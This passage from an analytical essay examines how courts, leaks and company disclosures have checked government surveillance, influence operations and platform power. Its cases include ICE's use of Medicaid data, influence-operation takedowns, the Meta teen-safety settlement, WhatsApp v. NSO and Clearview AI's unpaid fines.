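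The government returned with written policies, and Chhabria questioned its lawyers at a hearing on 9 December. They said that ICE could obtain information only about people who were neither citizens nor permanent residents. In its next brief, the government conceded that the policy did not rule out obtaining data on citizens. Few journalists could have exposed that contradiction, because they can't force a department to answer.

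Chhabria issued his second ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), on 29 December. He held that Congress had clearly entitled ICE to basic information about people living in the country unlawfully. For the 22 states, the Medicaid agency could share only these people's immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number, and nothing about citizens or lawful residents. The court therefore approved a large part of the data sharing. People who think it wrong to use health records to find immigrants disagree with the law that Congress passed, and better oversight of ICE would not settle that disagreement.

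The departments soon broke the limits. On 7 January 2026 the Medicaid agency sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, about refugees in Minnesota, included American citizens. The states suspected a breach and returned to court in March. At a hearing on 30 April the government agreed to temporarily stop using the 22 states' data, according to Law360's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. In late May, after officials admitted the improper sharing, Chhabria also paused further transfers.

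NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE still had copies of Medicaid data it was supposed to have deleted. In July, the government admitted that the Medicaid agency had accidentally sent ICE the same file of millions of names again. ICE deleted the new copy and said it had not used it for law enforcement. A broader search the next day found that half a dozen users still had the January version. The ICE official who reported this to the court could not promise that the search had found every copy.

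The states' lawyers then revealed that ICE had passed the data to Palantir. When they asked how officials had made sure that contractors deleted it, the government replied that the data had gone through a Microsoft Teams chat and that someone had deleted it there. Palantir told NPR that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions and that its customers control their own data. The company and the agency each had an account of who was responsible. Palantir runs the ELITE app, which uses addresses from HHS, but no one has proved that any of the improperly shared records reached it.

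In the lawsuit that exposed the breaches, Chhabria ruled on 3 September that ICE could not have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He also told the two sides to agree on protection for others in the country lawfully but temporarily. The reported remedies restrict access to the data but do not punish anyone for mishandling it. They also depend on who sues. A New York judge refused to block a separate HHS plan to share aid recipients' information because the charities that brought the case had not shown irreparable harm, as reported in Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*.

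Political leadership, rather than weak oversight, set the government's aim and explains much of what ICE did. President Trump wanted mass deportations, and an executive order of March 2025 had already called for more data sharing between agencies. Weak oversight affected how far ICE could go and whose records it could get. Between the summer and December of 2025, the government and its technology stayed nearly the same, but a court that had played no part began setting detailed limits. ICE's permitted access shrank from apparently everything about everyone to a few facts about some people. Because so little else changed, the comparison helps isolate the effect of court oversight on permitted access. Later breaches show that actual access did not always stay within those limits.

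Using surveillance systems to deport people under laws that an elected legislature passed is not in itself technoauthoritarian, but using them against critics would be much closer to it. *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors* (Chen, October 2026) describes claims that ICE was doing this, which a lawyer for the protesters called an infringement of their right to free speech. *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (Kimery, 2026) reports that court records from Maine show how ICE's records on a person can feed into screening at the border. In answers to questions from EFF, Palantir has denied creating a database of protesters. Both the denial and the claims could be true if ICE officers entered protesters into software that Palantir built for ordinary cases. A court finding that officers did so because those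 people had protested lawfully would be the clearest evidence in this case of a step from surveillance to political control.

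## Leaks, interviews and company disclosures about influence operations

Influence operations are coordinated and usually covert efforts to shape political opinion or behaviour, often through fake accounts. The people who run them hide their identities, and much of the evidence of who they are is on the platforms' servers. Outsiders can rarely force anyone to disclose it, whereas the judge in the Medicaid lawsuit could order the government to explain what it had done with patients' records. The public therefore depends on what companies choose to publish, what their employees choose to leak and, occasionally, what intelligence a government chooses to release.

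### How operators work and how platforms find them

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from France and Spain by freelancers who were probably working for Russians. The freelancers used fake profiles, some apparently bought from account farms, to run Facebook Pages that looked like local brands in France and seven African countries. To get round Meta's rules on political advertising, they first paid for patriotic advertisements without political content. Once the Pages had a real audience, they posted political material, such as support for military cooperation between Moscow and the Sahel. They spent about $21,400 on advertisements, and about 184,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages.

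Other operators fake the audience as well. An Israeli network that apparently worked for several paying clients posed as local news outlets, religious groups and activists. In a tactic its operators called "Mother-Child", it surrounded its main accounts with automated ones that used AI to write relevant comments, so that the main accounts would look popular and reach more people.

A platform can catch such networks without judging what they post, because it can see IP addresses, login patterns and devices. It might notice, for example, that thirty supposed strangers in Lyon and Dakar all use the same phone. Every network in Meta's August 2026 report had used generative AI, but Meta says it could still detect them from behavioural and technical signals. The report covers only the networks Meta caught, so any that AI helped to escape detection would be missing from it.

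Identifying who is behind a network of accounts is difficult. A login from China does not show whether the Chinese government, a contractor or an enthusiastic nationalist wrote the post. Twitter once attributed 228 accounts to Russia and later decided they were more likely Venezuelan. Outside researchers can compare several platforms, but they can't see the login data. When a platform bans an account, the account's posts may vanish, along with any record of who responded to them, as Goodwin and Jackson (2022) explain in *Global Perspectives on Influence Operations Investigations*.

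Removal is also only a small setback for the operators. Meta first reported on Doppelganger, a Russian campaign, in 2022. The campaign became inactive in January 2026 and returned in March to target Hungary before its election. Meta says it usually blocks Doppelganger's advertisements before anyone sees them, but concedes that disruption rarely ends such operations.

### The rise and decline of voluntary disclosure

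Before the 2016 American election, platforms generally had no clear policy against operations like the Internet Research Agency's and no team to prevent them. Congressional hearings and public anger changed this, as François and douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*. In April 2017, Facebook said only that its data did "not contradict" the American intelligence agencies' finding of Russian interference. Over the next three years, Facebook, Twitter, Google and Reddit began to report regularly on the operations they removed.

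Platform disclosures depended heavily on political pressure, as the French case shows. An operation from Russia targeted France's 2017 election with similar methods, but French lawmakers made no comparable effort to investigate it. Four years later, no platform had published detailed information about the operation.

Twitter released the most data. Between October 2018 and early 2022 it published 37 datasets on operations from 17 countries, containing more than 200 million posts. X, as Twitter is now called, says on its website that it has stopped public releases and gives data to approved researchers instead. In October 2022, the day before Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter gave researchers data on six networks that had targeted the American midterm elections. According to DiResta's *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, 592,333 of the networks' 705,864 tweets, or 84 per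 cent, got no likes. Without the data, outsiders could not have known that the networks had largely failed.

The collaboration soon broke down, partly because Republican politicians and others denounced it as censorship. Musk later dismissed X's election integrity team, accusing it of "undermining election integrity", according to Politico's *Musk ousts X team curbing election disinformation*. In early 2024, Stanford Internet Observatory researchers found that 86 accounts from foreign networks that Meta had identified were still active on X, and that 81 of them were linked to China, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Press Herald.

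In 2026 X announced its first public takedown in years. It had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, and about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. X did not say how many people had seen those posts or what the rest of the accounts were doing. DiResta objects that politicians then spoke as if all 200,000 had been stirring up opposition to data centres. A researcher at Clemson University reconstructed part of the network and found that it had almost no audience. DiResta has a stake in the dispute because she helped run the Stanford observatory, which closed under political pressure, but anyone can check that X left this information out.

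Meta still publishes reports on influence operations, but less often. Its list of disclosures shows mostly monthly reports in 2020 and 2021, quarterly ones from 2022 and half-yearly ones in 2026. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta says the latest change is meant to match the reporting schedule of the EU's Digital Services Act. This may be an excuse, but if it is the real reason, a law intended to increase transparency has led Meta to report less often.

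Meta has dropped other kinds of disclosure too. Gleicher (2020) presented *Inauthentic Behavior Report* as the first of a series on deception that falls short of a full influence operation, but a year later Facebook had not published a second. Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr also notified users who had interacted with Russian accounts, but soon stopped. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading. Meta still gives vetted researchers data on the networks it removes.

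Companies can also avoid disclosure by choosing a different label. People expect Facebook to describe a network it classifies as "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for influence operations, but if it classifies the same accounts as spam, it can simply include them in a total of many millions. François and douek add that companies which disclose more tend to attract more blame. By August 2021 Facebook had disclosed 157 operations, Google 65, Twitter 38 and Reddit 3, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the difference reflects actual manipulation.

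### Whose operations Meta and Twitter removed

Mugurtay, Duygu and Varol (2024) examined these choices in *Politics and Propaganda on Social Media*. They collected the companies' announcements from 2018 to 2022 and kept those that linked an operation to a government, army, ruling party or other state body. Meta had acted against such operations from 48 countries and Twitter from 22. They then used data on 168 countries to test what distinguished these countries from the rest.

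Less democratic countries were more likely to appear in Meta's and Twitter's announcements. A country that scored 0.1 points higher on V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which runs from 0 to 1, had about 21 per cent lower odds of appearing in Meta's announcements and 31 per cent lower odds for Twitter's. These estimates account for political stability, income, population and how often a country votes with the United States at the United Nations. The Meta result is less secure because it isn't statistically significant when the model accounts only for political stability.

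The companies did not seem to spare countries friendly to the United States or their own best markets. Voting with the United States made no significant difference by itself, and countries with large populations were more likely to appear in the removals. But Mugurtay and colleagues warn that their results do not show that authoritarian governments run more influence operations. Such governments may run more, or the companies may look harder for their operations, and it is impossible to tell which from a study of removals.

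Meta announced 116 state-linked operations and described only 38 of them as foreign interference. Most of the others presumably targeted the operators' fellow citizens. Similarly, many investigators in South America, Africa and Europe told Goodwin and Jackson that they think domestic operators are the most common, although governments and donors pay more attention to Russia. Domestic operations also matter more to the argument about technoauthoritarian rule, because a government that deceives its own voters weakens their power to remove it.

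### What Zhang and Haugen revealed

Sophie Zhang, a data scientist who worked on fake engagement at Facebook, found two influence operations on the platform. BuzzFeed News reported on her farewell memo in September 2020, and she later gave The Guardian a fuller account. In Honduras, an administrator of President Juan Orlando Hernández's Facebook Page also controlled hundreds of Pages that looked like ordinary people's profiles, and used them to make the president's posts seem popular. Facebook banned fake accounts but allowed one person to run many Pages. Zhang reported the network in 2018, and Facebook removed it in July 2019. She said it began to return within two weeks.

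In Azerbaijan, thousands of similar Pages flooded the opposition and independent news outlets with hostile comments. Zhang said Facebook took about a year to start investigating after she reported them. It removed the network in October 2020, a month after she left, and linked it to the ruling party's youth wing.

Facebook replied that it fundamentally disagreed with Zhang's description of its priorities. It said it had removed more than 100 networks worldwide and investigated the issues she raised. The removal of the Honduran and Azerbaijani networks confirms that both existed, and Meta's list includes the Honduran one. Zhang's explanation for the delays, that managers cared most about rich countries and bad publicity, is harder to verify because it relies largely on what she saw and heard inside the company. She also did not measure how many Hondurans or Azerbaijanis changed their minds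 because of the networks.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, took thousands of pages of internal documents, which The Wall Street Journal began reporting on in September 2021. The documents reveal more about what Facebook knew of its own effects than about covert operations. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that people commented on and shared. Political parties in Europe then complained to its researchers that the change rewarded attacks. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from 50 to 80 per cent. Trials of individual users do not detect such changes in what parties post.

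Another document showed that 87 per cent of Facebook's spending on classifying misinformation went to the United States, although North Americans made up only about a tenth of its daily users. Facebook said the figure was incomplete because it excluded outside fact-checkers, most of whom work in other countries. Mark Zuckerberg accused journalists of using leaked documents selectively to give a false picture of the company. Haugen chose what to copy and editors chose what to print, but Facebook had the rest of the documents and could have published any that corrected the picture. The leak is good evidence of what employees told one another and their managers. It doesn't show that each internal study was right, or that managers rejected a proposal for the reasons its supporters suspected.

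### The UN's findings on Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began a campaign of violence that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful for spreading hatred, in a country where most users thought of Facebook as the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective and regretted that Facebook could not provide data on hate speech in Myanmar.

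Facebook banned senior Myanmar military officers, including the head of the army, in August 2018. That November, after an assessment it had commissioned, the company agreed that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Facebook also traced covert Pages to the army. Mugurtay and colleagues note that some of these Pages mostly covered beauty and wellbeing, which can attract an audience with no interest in politics.

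The mission did not measure how much violence the posts caused, and asked for an independent examination of that question. Rohingya refugees later sued the company. The army had persecuted the Rohingya long before Facebook became popular, so the platform doesn't explain why the army wanted to expel them. There is much stronger evidence that Facebook gave the army a cheap way to reach the public and that nobody in Myanmar could make the company act.

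### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had been polling in single digits, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 per cent of the vote. He had declared no campaign spending, and many voters knew him from TikTok. On 4 December President Klaus Iohannis released intelligence documents about the campaign. They described around 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active two weeks before the vote, and one user who had paid influencers about $381,000. Two days later, the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

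The documents made a plausible case that much of Georgescu's promotion was coordinated and paid for without disclosure. The documents compared the methods to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no public proof that Russia had directed this one. Outsiders couldn't check the claim about the 25,000 accounts because neither the intelligence services nor TikTok published the underlying data. Later that month, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, a mainstream rival, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party denied intending to promote him.

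No one has shown how many votes the campaign changed either. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. TikTok and the Romanian intelligence services both kept the decisive records to themselves, so voters had no reliable way to tell whether hidden money on the platform had helped a candidate come close to the presidency, as the services claimed, or whether the state had cancelled a vote on faulty evidence.

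### Operations that use chatbots

Chatbot companies can see parts of an influence operation that platforms usually miss, because operators also use chatbots for office work. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian group, which it called Dark Clark, that mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. The group appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The centre's local employees did real research and apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. Much of the operation aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, and part of it seemed intended to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

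Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated one operation's reach as Category 5 on a scale of 1 to 6. OpenAI had never disrupted an operation at that level before. An Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, which is fairly firm evidence of reach because anyone can look for the articles. The Russian operatives also said that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had an incentive to exaggerate to whoever was paying them.

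Most of the other operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 look less successful. In June, OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) described accounts, probably from China, that posed as Americans and complained about data centres. OpenAI found no sign that the posts had spread much beyond the operation's own accounts. Independent researchers considered the evidence of coordinated Chinese interference weak, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026). OpenAI depends on data centres and could benefit if people associated critics of data centres with China, which makes its admission that the campaign failed more credible.

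AI developers, like platforms, choose which cases to disclose. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers eight months of activity, describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not as typical misuse. Readers therefore cannot use such reports to estimate how many influence operations use AI. An operator who downloads a model and runs it privately also leaves no record with the developer.

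### Governments that want criticism removed

The power to remove accounts is also useful to governments that want to silence real critics. *Regulation or Repression?* (Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines government pressure on platforms in India and Thailand. It draws on public records and interviews with 15 people, including current and former platform staff, dissidents and digital rights advocates.

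During farmers' protests in February 2021, the Indian government ordered Twitter to take down 1,178 accounts that it said belonged to Sikh and Pakistani extremists. Twitter removed 500 but refused to remove the accounts of journalists and activists. Police later raided its offices after it labelled a tweet by a spokesperson for the ruling party, the BJP, as manipulated. In June the government withdrew Twitter's legal protection from liability for what users post, saying the company had failed to appoint a compliance officer, and Twitter soon gave in.

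The Thai government demanded that Facebook block Royalist Marketplace, a group with at least a million members that discussed the monarchy. Facebook resisted for a time, then blocked the group inside Thailand. A former employee said the company had feared that police would charge its local staff with insulting the monarchy, which carries harsh prison sentences. Some staff worried about relatives in the civil service. Twitter had no staff in Thailand at the time and faced less pressure.

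Governments also have economic leverage over platforms. In 2016 a Thai official proposed taxing platforms' advertising revenue and exempting those that helped defend "national security". Some experts doubt that Thailand would carry out such a threat, because its businesses rely on foreign platforms for online sales. India has far more users, and at the time it had a home-grown alternative to Twitter that BJP members promoted. Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra conclude that India's market and laws give its government more power over platforms than Thailand's government has.

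The demands and the removals are well documented, but the companies' motives are less certain. Platform employees may prefer to blame a government for decisions that also suited the business, and the interviewees are anonymous. A comparison of two countries also can't show which kind of pressure matters most, because the countries differ in too many ways.

The Indian and Thai governments both presented some of their measures as ways to make platforms more accountable. India created committees to hear appeals against platforms' decisions, but the central government appoints the members. In 2015, India's Supreme Court struck down a law against offensive online messages, but authorities kept using it. In Thailand, a 2022 rule let individuals ask platforms to remove content and required them to do so within 24 hours if the content was judged harmful to national security. People who had posted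 the content still had no way to challenge a complaint when Sombatpoonsiri and Mahapatra published their study.

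## Legal cases in which companies were and were not held liable

Platforms choose what to publish about influence operations, but when a lawsuit against a company in an American court reaches discovery, the company has to hand over relevant internal documents, and its executives may have to answer questions under oath. For years few complaints about platforms got that far, because judges dismissed them under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996.

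### Section 230 and product design

Congress passed that law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, because two court rulings had exposed online services that moderated users' posts to more legal risk than services that did not. In 1991 a judge held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what users posted, was not liable for a defamatory item. In 1995 another judge held that its competitor Prodigy could be liable, largely because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of something another person posted. A second provision protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The immunity does not cover federal crimes, copyright claims or content that the service helped to create.

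Courts read Section 230 broadly. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, someone posted advertisements on America Online for T-shirts that joked about the attack. The advertisements gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received death threats and repeatedly complained to the company. In 1997, a federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected America Online even though it knew about the posts.

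That ruling has a good defence. If a complaint were enough to create liability, a politician could get an accurate post about a bribe removed by threatening to sue, since the platform would gain little by defending it. But a judge who dismisses a suit at the outset never orders discovery, so the immunity also keeps companies' documents private.

Plaintiffs have avoided Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of users' posts. In 2017, three young men died in Wisconsin when their car hit a tree at over 100 miles an hour. Shortly before the crash, one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed the car's speed. Their parents argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving, and in 2021 a federal appeals court let their lawsuit proceed. The court reasoned that the claim treated Snap as the maker of a dangerous product and did not depend on anyone posting a picture.

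The distinction is harder to draw for a recommendation algorithm, which chooses among other people's posts. In 2019 one appeals court held that Section 230 protected Facebook's recommendations of posts by Hamas. In 2024 another held that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own speech, in a suit over a ten-year-old who died after the app showed her videos of a choking "challenge". The Supreme Court declined to settle the question in 2023.

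### Children's safety and the Meta settlement

The design argument had its first big test before a jury in Los Angeles in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said more than a decade of constantly using sites including Instagram and YouTube had given her anxiety, depression and a distorted view of her body. The jury awarded her $6 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026).

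The same month, a New Mexico jury imposed about $375 million in civil penalties on Meta in a case about misleading the public over children's safety. In August, a judge there likened the company to a polluting factory and ordered it to limit young people's time on its apps and pay another $567 million to repair the harm.

A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Twenty-nine states accused Meta of violating federal law by collecting data from children under 13, and four of them led claims that it had knowingly designed Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use while misleading people about safety. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, the states relied heavily on Meta's own research and messages, obtained through discovery. Jurors heard from the head of Instagram and from current and former employees who had studied teenagers' use of the apps. Lawyers also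 expected to call Mark Zuckerberg, but the two sides settled in the second week.

Press reports gave different figures for the settlement because they counted different things. The Maryland Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Settlement with Big Tech Giant Meta* (2026) puts it at up to $17.1 billion for 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories. Texas settled separately for roughly $1 billion. Meta's announcement (2026) combined the two deals, so it counted 52 attorneys general, while the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) counted 51. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reported a maximum of $17.2 billion, which matches the main agreement plus $75 million in legal fees.

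| | Main agreement, without Texas | With Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | $17.1 billion | about $18 billion |
| Guaranteed over ten years | $12.19 billion | about $12.7 billion |
| Conditional on rivals | about $4.9 billion | about $5.3 billion |

Meta owes the conditional part of the settlement only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Half of that part depends on each company. In *Meta’s $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026), Rossini calls the deal an attempt to constrain those two rivals. The condition helps Meta commercially, because teenagers who reach a limit on Instagram could otherwise switch to TikTok. It also gives the states a better chance of changing the whole industry, if the rivals agree.

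Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the day the parties filed it, so a court can enforce its terms. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram, which only a parent can lift, and a block from midnight to 6 a.m. They can choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. Meta must respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data and can report concerns directly to the states.

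Critics found gaps in the settlement almost immediately. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026), Bansal and Hendrix quote a Stanford researcher who notes that it does not restrict infinite scroll, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, who points out that the states apparently have to keep the audits confidential. The auditor's recommendations are not binding, though Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness. Gioino (2026) reports in *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* that New Mexico's attorney general, who did not join the settlement, complained that it leaves out protections his state won at trial.

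Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The states obtained money and changes to the product, but gave up a public judgment on whether the company had broken the law. *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with states* (Ortutay, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, so the full $18 billion, spread over ten years, comes to about 0.9 per cent of that revenue per year. The company had calculated that losing could cost as much as $1.4 trillion, while the states' lawyers considered about $200 billion more realistic (Fortune, 2026). Even on the lower figure, under the deterrence model, paying $18 billion would be the better choice once the chance of losing exceeded 9 per cent. Meta's shares rose by about 2 per cent that morning.

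The verdicts and the settlement concern children's safety, so they are only indirect evidence about political harms. They show that legal proceedings can uncover a platform's internal research and change how the platform works. This counts only partly against the strong form of Veitch's claim that law cannot check economic power, because the time limits bind Meta for five years unless its rivals join, and adults' feeds stay the same.

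A voter would have much more trouble bringing such a case. A teenager with an eating disorder has medical records and can describe years of use, but nobody has a comparable record of how a more hostile election campaign affected them, and any injury would fall on everybody. The voter would also face a constitutional obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that a platform's choices about which posts to show are often protected expression. A court would probably defend that protection most firmly where the posts are political.

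### The Rohingya suits

In December 2021, Rohingya refugees filed a class action in California that applied the design argument to political violence. They sought more than $150 billion, claiming that Facebook had released a defective product whose algorithms promoted hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar because hatred kept people on the platform. They expected Facebook to claim immunity under Section 230 and asked the court to apply Burmese law if it did, since Myanmar has no such immunity. Lawyers in London announced a parallel claim for refugees living outside the United States.

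A federal judge dismissed the California case because the refugees had sued too late, without deciding whether Facebook's design had contributed to the violence. The refugees appealed. Courts enforce deadlines because memories fade and companies discard records, but a two-year limit suits a car crash better than a mass expulsion, whose victims may need years to learn what part a company's algorithms played.

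Most of the evidence from Myanmar stayed private. Gambia, which had brought a genocide case against Myanmar at the International Court of Justice, asked an American court for the posts and accounts that Facebook had deleted in Myanmar. A magistrate judge ordered Facebook to hand over much of the material in September 2021. A more senior judge overturned the order before the end of the year, ruling that a federal privacy law protected the material.

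Facebook had already banned Myanmar's army chief and conceded that it had done too little, in response to the UN mission, reporters and campaigners. No court made it pay anything or explain itself to the people who had fled. The suit was dismissed because it was filed too late, so the dismissal is little evidence of whether Facebook was at fault.

### Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion penalty

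The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained its data on Facebook users from a personality quiz. About 270,000 people installed the quiz app, and Facebook's rules at the time let the app collect information about their friends too, so the data covered up to 87 million people. The consultancy worked for Ted Cruz's presidential campaign and then for Donald Trump's. In 2015, Facebook learned that the quiz's creator had passed on the data. It asked for the data to be deleted but did not tell the people affected. They found out in March 2018, when a former employee of the consultancy, Christopher Wylie, spoke to newspapers.

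The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish Facebook because a 2012 order already forbade the company to mislead users about their control over their data. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order, then by far the largest privacy penalty any regulator had imposed. The sum was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue. The maximum payment under the 2026 settlement is also about 9 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue, but Meta can spread it over ten years.

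Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the $5 billion settlement with Facebook. They objected that it released Facebook from liability for violations the FTC had not investigated, and that the agency had settled without taking Zuckerberg's testimony. Facebook's share price had risen when news of the amount first leaked.

Facebook's settlement with the FTC changed the company's procedures. Zuckerberg had to certify regularly that Facebook was complying and risked personal penalties if he did so falsely. Outside assessors reviewed the privacy programme. But in 2023 the FTC accused Meta of violating this order too, as it had accused Facebook of violating the first. If the 2023 accusation is right, the company's earlier penalty had limited deterrent effect.

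The FTC punished Facebook for deceiving users about privacy and did not have to determine whether Cambridge Analytica's methods worked, so the penalty does not prove that stolen data swung an election, although the case is often cited as proof. Britain's privacy regulator, which seized the consultancy's computers, reported in 2020 that the firm had mostly used common techniques, that its own staff had doubted some of its claims, and that it had no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum. The case does establish that Facebook let a political client's supplier take data on tens of millions of people, who heard about it only because an insider talked.

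The states' claims over the episode remained open until August 2026, when the children's settlement resolved them too. Insurance Journal lists $459 million for "other privacy claims", which probably refers to these. If so, the only clearly political claims in the deal account for less than 3 per cent of the money, and they were settled a decade after the election concerned.

### WhatsApp against NSO Group

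The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, the best-known commercial spyware, which governments buy to secretly read and control a target's phone. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp's servers to send Pegasus to about 1,400 people. A WhatsApp call could infect a phone even if the owner never answered. WhatsApp, which belongs to Meta, sued NSO that October, accusing it of breaking federal and Californian laws against computer hacking and violating WhatsApp's terms of service.

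NSO spent years trying to keep WhatsApp's case from reaching a jury. It first claimed the immunity of the foreign governments it served, but the courts rejected that claim. It then argued that Israeli law forbade it to produce its files. WhatsApp's lawyers told the Daily Journal that winning this dispute made it possible to question NSO's executives in London, according to an article reproduced by their firm, Davis Polk (2026). In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton found NSO liable and, in the same ruling, sanctioned it for withholding so much material.

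The evidence that did come out contradicted NSO's long-standing claim that its government clients operated Pegasus. Testimony from NSO's employees showed that a client did little more than enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. NSO also kept using WhatsApp to deliver Pegasus after WhatsApp sued. One court exhibit listed 1,223 of the targets by country, including 456 in Mexico and 100 in India.

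In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation, the cost of responding to the attack, and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. The ratio of the second sum to the first was

167,254,000 ÷ 444,719 ≈ 376.

The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Hamilton therefore cut the punitive award to exactly nine times the compensation:

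9 × 444,719 = 4,002,471.

With the compensation added, NSO owed $4,447,190. According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, Hamilton explained that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful surveillance in the smartphone era to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". But secret surveillance rarely leads to lawsuits, so the shortage of cases that justifies a low penalty is partly a result of the secrecy.

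The ratio also wrongly ties the punishment to WhatsApp's repair costs rather than to the harm to the people whose phones NSO attacked, who were not parties to the suit. Those costs were low because the repairs took engineers only some weeks. The final sum is about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 targets. An NSO executive testified that European governments had paid a standard price of about $7 million to watch 15 phones at a time, so one such contract would more than cover the judgment.

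The injunction probably matters more than the damages. Hamilton permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp, and NSO had told the court that such an order could force it out of business. But the order does not cover NSO's government customers or Meta's other products. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction during NSO's appeal, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025). NSO is challenging the finding of liability, the injunction and the damages before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal was still at the written-argument stage in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). The institute had filed a brief about the threat spyware poses to the press. Eleven other organisations argued in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that, without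 the injunction, NSO would continue to enable human rights violations.

Enforcing the injunction has proved difficult. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt over new messages that tried to trick users into opening malicious links. A Meta security engineer said he had found 23 WhatsApp accounts with technical signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp would not reveal exactly how he found them, because spyware makers could use the details to avoid detection. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had failed to provide "clear and convincing evidence", as Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*. She called its decision to limit the detail "a calculated risk". Both positions are reasonable, because a court should not punish a company on evidence it cannot examine, and WhatsApp should not have to publish its methods for catching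 spyware. Judges can sometimes review such material in private, as they do with state secrets.

NSO is the clearest case in this section of a company being held liable over a tool of political control, since governments have used Pegasus against journalists, activists and opposition politicians. But the plaintiff was one of the world's richest companies, and the governments that chose the targets were not parties to the case. *When Courts Reach The Merits, Spyware Loses* (Villegas Bravo, 2025) notes that nobody is required to tell victims about an infection, and that judges had dismissed earlier suits by individuals on procedural grounds. An appeals court revived one of those suits, brought by journalists from El Salvador, in July 2025, two months after the WhatsApp verdict.

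### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied billions of photos from social media and other websites and built a search engine for faces. A police officer can upload a photo of a stranger and get other photos of the same person, with links to where they appeared. Few people outside law enforcement had heard of the company before The New York Times investigated it in January 2020.

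European privacy regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing people's faces. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million the next year because Clearview had ignored its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024, bringing the total to €95.7 million. Clearview replied that it had no office or customers in the EU and that European law did not apply to it. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, pointing out that it had paid none of the fines and had carried on as before.

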